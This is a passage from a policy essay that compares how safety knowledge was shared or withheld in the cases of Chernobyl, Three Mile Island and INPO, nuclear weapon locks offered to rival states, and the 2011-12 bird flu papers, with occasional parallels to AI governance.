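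A crew that understood the rod effect would have had a strong reason not to let the margin fall so low. But they would have needed to know about the effect early in the shift, because the commission thought that from about 00:30 the emergency system could probably no longer have stopped the reactor without damaging the core. An explanation would have helped most in the operating rules or in training, months before the test.

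Some of the knowledge the operators lacked did not exist. The designers had made no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power, and the rules did not forbid running the reactor at 200 megawatts. Openness could not have given the operators an analysis that nobody had done, although it might have led outside experts to ask for one.

### The account of 1986 and its correction

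Within a week of the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director that the core's design, not the staff's actions, had caused it. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, knew by July that the design was at fault, according to a National Security Archive summary reposted by mashupmaster in *Hidden Cold War History*.

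In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented a different account to the IAEA in Vienna. Their report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The delegation admitted that steam raised the reactor's power but did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and repeated much of it.

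Shlyakhter and Wilson, citing a Soviet scientist's later article, report that the Soviet delegates to the Vienna meeting had orders not to meet foreigners or answer their questions. Valerii Legasov, who led the delegation, resisted the orders, and the meeting was more open than expected. Even so, he reportedly told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that October that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth. The Soviet government also classified its Vienna report at home, so for a time American engineers could read more about the accident than the staff of other RBMK plants could.

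When foreign analysts put the Vienna data into their own models, some could not reproduce the published rise in power from steam alone, so they proposed the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. Outsiders with incomplete data had found the fault in about a year, which suggests that an outside review before the accident could have found it too.

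The 1992 revision withdrew several of the accusations against the operators:

| Account of 1986 | IAEA in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade steady running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed |
| Operators broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so. It did not affect the accident |
| Operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
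| Operators let the margin fall too low | They did, but it was dangerous for reasons they did not know |

The IAEA's advisers still thought that the crew had shown very poor judgement, above all in changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned state. They also admitted that it might never be known for certain whether the rods were the final trigger. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought the revision was still wrong on important points. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the claim that the high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable, and complained that he had pointed out this error to the IAEA in 1987. Dyatlov had his own reputation to defend, but the IAEA had by then conceded much of the operators' case.

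### The repairs

The Soviet authorities announced their main technical measures less than six weeks after the explosion, when the official account still blamed the staff. The IAEA gives the following figures for the RBMK before and after the repairs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all cooling water | +4β to +5β | about +1β |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
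| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods in under 2.5 seconds |
| Margin at which staff must shut down | 15 rods | 30 rods |

To reduce the steam effect, engineers put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each core and kept more rods inserted. They later replaced the rods with a type that left no column of water beneath the graphite. The fast system took longer, with full-scale tests in 1987 and 1988.

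The Kurchatov Institute had asked for a faster system in 1976, and before the accident designers had proposed rods with longer absorbing sections. Some of the measures needed hardly any new equipment. One of the first was to readjust the limit switches so that nearly all the rods stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The plants could have done this in early 1984, when they received the letter about the rods.

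The value of a repair is easier to see after a disaster, and these repairs had drawbacks. Extra absorbers required more highly enriched fuel, and a higher margin meant that operators had to shut down more often. But the ministries could have weighed these drawbacks in 1984, and the engineers who faced the danger had no chance to argue for the repairs.

### Secrecy and the rival explanations

Shlyakhter and Wilson argue that where accidents are secret, people can learn only from their own mistakes. Their best example is the Leningrad accident, in which a crew countered xenon by pulling out almost all the control rods. The Chernobyl operators went more than ten years without a true account of that accident, and then did much the same as the Leningrad crew. Dyatlov said he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of this type. He presumably meant those at other plants, since the 1982 accident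 happened at his own.

But the two physicists' own list of causes is much longer. It includes the two design faults, the lack of a full safety analysis, unclear operating rules, and a test that nobody outside the plant had checked. They accept that no single cause explains the accident, and if they are right, secrecy alone cannot have made it inevitable.

Production pressure explains some decisions that secrecy cannot. The Chernobyl operators knew the 15-rod rule, yet on the morning of 25 April they ran the reactor below that limit for hours without shutting it down. The Shteynberg commission blamed a system of rewards and penalties that encouraged staff to put electricity output before safety. Yusov and colleagues consider the same pressure the main cause of the Leningrad accident, where the shift feared losing its bonus. The pressure also affected the designers, who avoided a rapid automatic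 shutdown in most emergencies because an RBMK supplied a large share of the power on its grid. But the operators could not sensibly weigh output against safety because they did not know how large the danger was.

Regulation was also weak. Until 1984, a division of the ministry that had built the first RBMK supervised nuclear safety. This division approved the Chernobyl design, which broke nine articles of the 1974 safety regulations by the Shteynberg commission's count. The designers should have listed every departure in their safety report, but they listed none. A stronger regulator could have demanded the list, whether or not the public saw it. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said the Soviet Union had also not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, but he did not attribute this to secrecy.

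The reactor's poor design was a necessary cause of the accident, because without it there would have been no dangerous fact to withhold from operators. Volkov concluded in 1987 that such an accident had been inevitable, but he blamed scientific managers for doing too few studies and ignoring conflicting results.

None of these explanations means the accident was inevitable, since a tighter limit on withdrawing rods might have prevented the explosion even in a country as secretive as the Soviet Union. Secrecy probably made the accident considerably more likely, mostly through what happened after Leningrad. Every RBMK operator needed to know that the rods sometimes added power, and there was little to gain from keeping this secret because an enemy could not have used it to build a weapon.

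## Confidential exchange among nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned down its emergency cooling, and the core partly melted. It was the worst accident at an American nuclear power station. Eighteen months earlier a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Several engineers wrote warnings about it. No law made the warnings secret, but nobody sent them to the people running Three Mile Island.

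### The warnings from Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. In each, a tank called the pressurizer kept the cooling water under high pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far. When the valve at Davis-Besse failed to close in September 1977, water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the tank rose. The operators trusted the level and interfered with the pumps that were replacing the lost water. This did not cause a serious accident because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

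The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission, had both investigated the earlier event. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell. The manufacturer and the regulator both received his analysis, but neither alerted the utilities. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

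At Three Mile Island, the crew took a light on the control panel to mean that an open valve was shut, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off. The operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak went on for over two hours. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Very little radioactive iodine escaped, but the commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

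This is stronger evidence of harm from missing knowledge than the Windscale fire, because the operators needed one simple instruction that several people could have given them. But publishing the facts might not have been enough. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Atomic Energy Commission had promised to Senator Gravel, was public and showed that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on, but the NRC made no systematic use of it. Operators needed somebody to pick out the few important events from a mass of reports and make sure every plant heard about them.

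### How the industry's institute works

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to exchange safety information in confidence. It is a nonprofit, and every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. The utilities shared a strong interest in preventing accidents, since another one anywhere could ruin them all. Most also had a local monopoly at the time, so they lost little by helping each other, unlike AI companies.

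The General Accounting Office's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes how the system works. INPO's staff review unusual events at all the plants, choose those that could happen elsewhere, and send the operators an analysis. In June 1989, for example, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew put a cable in the wrong place while trying to clear the fault, two pumps lost power, and the plant's staff had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent out its report on 27 September. The NRC's staff did not see a need for their own notice until December, and then dropped it because the industry already knew.

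INPO also inspected each plant about every 17 months and judged it by standards above the legal minimum. It cannot fine a company or close a reactor, so it relies on pressure from other members. Chief executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poor plants have to answer for them (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, who ran a large electricity company, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less sure about two of his coal-fired ones. Companies can also compare their reactors with the rest of the industry through a shared database, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

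The evaluations go to the member companies and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to the companies' property and the cost of replacement electricity. The insurers that cover claims from people outside the plant did not receive the evaluations, at least in 1991. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants could read them but could not copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. The public could not see them.

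### Why members want confidentiality

INPO officials told GAO that plant staff would be less open if their comments could become public. They also said a company facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements. The second argument seems fairly strong. A plant can fall short of a very high standard and still be safe, but a published list of its shortcomings would look like a list of dangers. Companies might then press INPO to lower the standard.

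It is harder to know how much confidentiality adds to candour. The engineers who wrote about Davis-Besse were frank, and an operator at Three Mile Island had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but their employers and the regulator failed to act. Confidentiality may do more to persuade companies to share such warnings than to persuade engineers to write them. Soviet secrecy kept facts about RBMK reactors from their operators, whereas INPO restricts what outsiders can read so that operators can read more.

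### The fight over INPO's reports

*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1992 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ended an eight-year dispute over whether the public could obtain INPO's event reports. In 1984, a campaign group had asked the NRC for the agency's copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to federal records, with nine exemptions. The NRC refused, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information.

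Under a 1974 precedent, such information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The first condition was hard for the NRC to argue because it conceded that it could make its licensees hand over the reports. Its best remaining argument was that the reports would be worse if they were forced. In 1991 a panel of three judges asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and set aside the panel's decision, so the employees never had to testify.

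The full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It limited the 1974 test to information that suppliers are obliged to provide. Information they volunteered would be confidential if they did not customarily release it to the public. The majority thought it "a matter of common sense" that suppliers would stop cooperating if the government broke their confidence. That may well be right, but the majority relied on this reasoning instead of the evidence that the panel had wanted.

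The campaigners objected that an agency and an industry could now hide information by agreeing to make its submission voluntary. They alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority did not decide whether this was true, but replied that the Act does not oblige agencies to regulate in whatever way gives the public the most information. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in dissent that the reports would serve the Act's purpose by helping people judge how well the NRC was doing its job. She also warned that companies could make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to show that this was their custom.

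The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. In 2019 it dropped the older test in a dispute about food-stamp sales at grocery shops. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The supplier no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, even if the law compelled it to provide the information. INPO's reports would easily pass the new test.

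The Act separately requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. According to the Department of Justice, courts disagree about what this means. Some want an explanation of how release would damage the supplier's business, while a federal court in California has held that the loss of privacy is sufficient harm.

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, a passengers' group asked for the documents the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on when it let the aircraft fly again. The agency found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them, including some of its own comments on Boeing's work. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", but the D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) treated such promises as too vague to count and upheld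 the agency. Outside engineers therefore could not fully check the repair, although six aviation safety experts had supported the request. The argument for INPO's confidentiality does not justify this much secrecy, because Boeing was seeking official approval for its aircraft rather than volunteering frank reports to help other manufacturers.

### Has it made reactors safer?

American reactors have performed much better since INPO began work. They produced a little under 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in most years since 2000. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Around 100 reactors were running for most of that time, so this record covers more than 4,000 reactor-years.

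Three Mile Island happened after a little over 400 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the chance of the only such accident happening so early would be just under one in ten. The record is therefore some evidence that reactors became safer, but it isn't conclusive.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much. Every American operator joined, so there are no American plants outside the system for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Operators had financial reasons to improve as well. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A 1998 MIT modelling study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is useful evidence because each unexpected shutdown is a sign that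 something went wrong, but a model cannot fully separate INPO's influence from everything else that changed in the same years.

### Who checks the inspectors

INPO inspects the utilities that oversee it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this arrangement unique and describes it as self-regulation through peer review. Outsiders cannot compare INPO's evaluations with what later happens at the plants, so they cannot tell whether its inspectors are strict.

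The arrangement has also reduced what the public learns from the government. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so the loss was small, and operators must still file public reports of significant events with the NRC. The public mostly lost the analysis that linked similar faults at different plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless.

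The regulator may also come to rely on inspections that it does not control. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC had recently told its resident inspectors to read every evaluation and check that the company had reported any significant problem, which partly answers the critics. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has since defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and that he called INPO's reviews far more intrusive than the NRC's own.

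Membership in INPO is voluntary, and some newer companies have been slow to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join the institute itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). The NRC plans to inspect less, and if other companies stay out of INPO, it will also know less about their safety culture.

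### WANO and Fukushima

After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

After a flood struck the Blayais plant in France in 1999, European countries greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) writes that Japanese operators knew about this, and that TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, could and should have upgraded it. The Japanese regulator also failed to review TEPCO's own tsunami simulations, and a paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2022) describes the regulator as a captive of the industry it regulated.

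Peer review is supposed to make companies act, and here it did not, although supporters of confidential exchange can fairly reply that the exchange worked and the company ignored the result. WANO seems to have accepted part of that criticism of peer review. *Safety seven years on*, by its chief executive, Prozesky, describes 12 projects for members after the accident, including reviews of their emergency plans. WANO's *Peer review* adds that it moved towards reviewing plants every four years, with a follow-up after two, which was still much less often than INPO inspected American plants in 1991. An independent regulator with access to the reviews could have required TEPCO to explain why it had not acted on the lesson from Blayais.

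## Sharing nuclear-weapon safety devices with rival states

Nuclear plant operators exchange safety knowledge because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. Rival nuclear powers have a similar common interest, since each would be in danger if someone fired the other's weapons without orders. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops people from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its own weapons in the early 1960s, and has since had to decide several times whether to help an enemy, or a partner it did not fully trust, do the same.

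### How the lock works

The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were little more than locks in a weapon's control and firing systems. Later versions encrypt some of the settings needed for a proper nuclear explosion, so a thief who gets past the lock still cannot produce one. Some also contain devices that wreck the weapon, without a nuclear explosion, if somebody tampers with it.

The code for a permissive action link (PAL) can be short if the lock allows few guesses. Six digits give a million possible codes, so a thief who gets ten tries has one chance in 100,000. Limiting guesses doesn't help if the thief can bypass the lock by cutting a wire. Engineers therefore bury the lock inside the weapon and run essential parts of the firing system through it, which they can do only if they know how that warhead works. A PAL can't stop a leader who has the code, and it can't prevent a fire from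 setting off the warhead's explosives, so other safety features have to do that.

At first, American officials worried mainly about their own weapons in allied countries. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy safety devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

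Good locks on Soviet missiles would have protected both the Soviet Union and the United States. If a Soviet officer had fired a missile without orders, it would have destroyed its American target, and the President might have retaliated before learning that nobody in Moscow had wanted the attack.

### Four attempts to help a rival

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). American officials managed to share safety technology with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and with Russia after 1991. They did not share permissive action links (PALs) with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001.

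The United States needed very little contact with the Soviet Union to share the idea of nuclear-weapon locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan. He explained the idea and the reason for it but gave no drawings. Soviet engineers knew their own warheads and could design locks to suit them. The Soviet Union later had locks, though it is hard to show how much American hints helped its designers and how much they would have done anyway.

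Chinese specialists asked about permissive action links (PALs), but the United States did not provide them. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as eager to learn and a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for much of the 1990s, when American and Chinese laboratories were building up contacts. Those contacts broke down in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

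Some cooperation on guarding nuclear material resumed later, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026) writes that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026.

Russia received much more practical help. The Soviet collapse had left warheads and bomb material poorly guarded, and American and Russian laboratories worked together for years to protect and count them. Their engineers visited each other's sites and installed equipment together. Much of this work involved fences, sensors and inventories, so neither side had to show the other the inside of a warhead.

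The United States spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal. David Sanger and William Broad revealed the programme in the New York Times in November 2007. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007) recounts that the newspaper had held the story for three years after the Bush administration asked it to wait. The money bought helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, and was paying for a training centre, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

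The administration debated sharing permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan and decided that it legally could not, according to the Times article quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers, including Pakistan, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty arguably covers PALs because they are locks built into the warhead and could be considered part of it.

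The Times reported that Pakistani officials feared an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office called the Times article distorted and said that its "red lines" had always been clear. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* finds that both American law and Pakistani sensitivities limited the help. Pakistan has since said that it uses its own coded locks, but outsiders cannot test how good they are.

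### Why a speech was enough only once

Ding explains the pattern by the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A state can share a simple idea in a speech. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his argument that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because the two sides must cooperate closely on technical work and each risks exposing sensitive information.

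Sharing complex devices requires direct contact between engineers because much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing the work and impossible to write down fully. A drawing of a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, shows where the parts go but much less about how an intruder might bypass them or which faults appear after years of heat and vibration. An experienced American engineer could point out such problems by examining the other country's lock, but would also learn a good deal about the warhead, and the engineer's questions would reveal something about American designs.

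The four cases fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Washington urgently feared theft in Russia and was willing to pay for years of work there. With Pakistan, the treaty might have barred sharing PALs even if the two countries had been close allies. China is a more useful comparison because it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so the treaty's ban on helping other countries did not apply. Mistrust probably mattered more there, although American secrecy law was still an obstacle. China and Russia are also hard to compare evenly, because sharing a lock that goes inside a warhead reveals more than helping to fence a storage site.

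No public evidence links the refusals to an unauthorised use of a Chinese or Pakistani weapon. Any harm would have been a higher risk over many years, which is much harder to trace than the effects of the missing warnings at Chernobyl or Three Mile Island.

### Indirect guidance to France

France was a US ally, but it had withdrawn from NATO's military command in 1966 and built its nuclear weapons independently. Many of the papers on its dealings with Washington are now public, and they show in unusual detail how officials worked around the law.

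The Atomic Energy Act restricted what the United States could give any foreign government. In 1971 an American official, John Foster, wrote to his French counterpart, Jean Blancard, proposing an exchange on nuclear safety. In the letter, included in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (Rogers 1971), Foster named procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss. He excluded Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, a category that mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still secret despite its name.

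The French wanted help with missiles and warheads as well as safety advice. On 27 July 1973 their armed forces minister, Robert Galley, secretly visited Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to ask for this help. Galley said that only five people in France knew he was there. He suggested that the Americans could give guidelines instead of technology. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), an American general at the meeting summed this up as "Show us the deadends." Kissinger said the Americans could offer guidance "on the wrong and the right road", but warned that the Atomic Energy Act was ambiguous and that Congress would resist.

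In this method, which became known as negative guidance, the French would describe several possible designs and the Americans would tell them which ones would fail. An announcement of the declassified papers, carried by History News Network (2011), compares the method to the game of twenty questions. An official could reveal a great deal this way without handing over any drawings, because each yes or no can halve the number of remaining possibilities. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one design from about a million.

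In 1975 the Defense Department had samples of French missile parts and wanted to expose them to radiation from an American nuclear test. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two of Kissinger's staff, advised him to allow the test but keep the results from the French, because of doubts about the Atomic Energy Act. They admitted that withholding the results would be difficult, since the French needed only "a simple confirmation" that the parts were acceptable.

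Officials refused some requests outright. In the 1975 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told President Ford that helping with warhead design, or testing French warheads in Nevada, would need approval from Congress, and he recommended avoiding such subjects. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) records that the Americans declined that November to help design a trigger, citing the Act.

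Whether they stayed within the law is still in dispute. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman wrote that the programme had "almost certainly" broken it. The government denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, and pointed to a 1961 agreement with France, which the two countries had amended in 1985 to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities. Bruno Tertrais, a French security researcher, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that the 1985 amendment brought the work into line with American law, which suggests that some of it had not complied before. He thinks the earlier help may have violated the spirit of the Act and at times perhaps its letter.

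The recorded examples of negative guidance concern missiles and warheads, so they are only indirect evidence about locks. The French seem to have had little to learn about safety. After one round of talks, the American team was impressed that French practice was as good as its own, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. A Pentagon official noted in 1974 that French political leaders did not find the programme on safety and warhead handling particularly valuable. The law therefore probably did little to make French weapons less safe.

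The same official files show that Washington did not always treat safety as a shared interest. In March 1974, during a diplomatic quarrel with France, the Pentagon planned to freeze or slow both the missile programme and the safety programme, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. Slowing the safety talks to put pressure on Paris made little sense if safer French weapons also protected Americans. The Pentagon could do so partly because the same officials handled both programmes.

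### Objections to making a rival safer

A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may deploy those weapons more readily, and some American evidence supports this. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies in Europe until plans to install permissive action links (PALs) were under way, so these locks made it easier to send more.

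Defenders of sharing can reply that locks make each weapon less dangerous. If a lock cuts the yearly chance of unauthorised use to a tenth of what it was for each weapon that is ready to fire, the country's total risk would rise only if it had more than ten times as many ready weapons. This is a good argument for helping a country like the Soviet Union, which already had many weapons on alert. It is weaker for Pakistan, which has reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. That separation is a strong safeguard against an unauthorised launch, and a lock might persuade the generals to give it up.

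Safety help can also improve a rival's weapons. The cooperation with France that Kissinger described as nuclear safety in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* included instruments and containment methods for underground tests. These would reduce fallout by encouraging France to stop testing in the open air, but designers can also use good instruments to learn more about how their weapons perform. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises the same worry about helping China with AI safety. This objection applies less to locks than to test equipment because locks don't increase a weapon's range or power, though they may make its owner more confident in using it as a threat.

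American officials also worried about revealing weaknesses in their own weapons. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* allowed some advice on making French submarines and missile silos harder to destroy, but barred specific information about the vulnerabilities of American missile systems. A PAL design could be just as sensitive, because a rival who studied one might learn how to unlock a stolen American weapon or make the locks jam.

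A well-made lock should stay secure even when people know its design, as long as the code is secret, but its tamper protection probably works better if a thief does not know what to expect. The United States could more safely share the principle, or an older design that American weapons no longer use, and let the other country build its own lock. This would also remove Pakistan's fear that an American lock might contain a kill switch. But Pakistani engineers would then lack the practical advice that is hardest to put in writing. Negative guidance, in which they describe their lock and an American tells them where it would fail, could supply some of that advice, but they would first have to explain their warhead to a government they suspected of wanting to disable it.

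## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to publish the main finding of two bird flu studies, to warn the world, but to leave out the details that would help someone repeat the experiments. The request resembled the way the United States had told the Soviet Union about weapon locks without handing over any drawings. The US government backed the board, but both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

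### The studies and the board

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. The Congressional Research Service counts 364 deaths among the 615 cases that the World Health Organization had confirmed by February 2013. Doctors may have missed many mild cases, so the true death rate is probably lower. Even a small fraction of that rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread as easily as ordinary flu.

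Before these studies, nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a form of the virus that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, though a virus that spreads in ferrets may not spread in humans. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

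NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* traces the board to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Biologists feared that the government would respond by censoring them, so they pushed for scientists to regulate themselves with a board's advice. Between its creation in 2004 and January 2012, the board reviewed only six papers. Two described the reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic, and the board merely asked the authors to spell out the benefits for public health.

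This time the board unanimously recommended that the journals withhold the methods and other details. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an essay in which 22 members gave their reasons. They considered the possible harm "of unusually high magnitude". They thought the basic result was valuable because governments could now prepare for a natural pandemic, but the methods might help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus as a weapon. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

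The recommendation was not binding. The Department of Health and Human Services passed it to the authors and editors but had no authority over the journals, and had once failed to dissuade a journal from publishing a sensitive paper. The editors of Science and Nature held the papers back and would not decide whether to remove details until the government explained how genuine researchers would get them.

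### From the request to publication

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other scientists announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals on 20 January 2012. US government agencies agreed to observe the pause, which ended up lasting a year.

In February the WHO brought together a small group of experts to discuss the papers. They concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks and recommended releasing the papers in full once the work had been properly explained to the public. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?* describes the group as prominent virologists and one bioethicist. Such a group was better qualified to judge the benefits of the research than how a terrorist might use it.

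The American board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full unanimously, and a revised version of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority now thought the data posed no immediate threat to public health or national security. It cited new information in the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease, and a classified security briefing. One member who had voted against Fouchier's paper complained that NIH had chosen speakers who favoured publication, and NIH replied by letter. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because some of the evidence was secret.

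In early April, Fouchier's own government in the Netherlands also told him that he needed an export licence to publish, and that he risked six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without one. Officials forbade him to discuss the work with foreigners. Dutch export rules, like American ones, normally exempted basic research, but the officials decided that the exemption did not apply here. Fouchier first said he would ignore them, then applied for the licence and received it.

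Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court over whether Fouchier had needed a licence. A Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing left to gain from the case. The appeals court did not decide whether scientists must get permission to publish basic research.

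### Why the plan to withhold details failed

The people who monitor flu viruses for dangerous changes had the strongest case for seeing the details, and many of them worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people. The board had urged the US government to set up a secure way to share the withheld material, but none existed in December 2011, and the government did not manage to create one in the following months.

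Researchers had warned the government about this gap years earlier. In 2007, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his collaborators studied a similar scenario and concluded that officials would need a way to give such results to a limited set of vetted users. Steinbruner told Scientific American that they had informed the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, said that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

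The WHO's experts also considered sharing the details selectively, but found that national laws and international agreements were obstacles. Under an agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2011, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and expect a share of the benefits in return. Both teams had obtained their samples through the WHO's network. A country that had supplied a virus and was then refused the results might have stopped sending samples. Withholding the details could therefore have deprived health authorities of other information that they needed at least as much.

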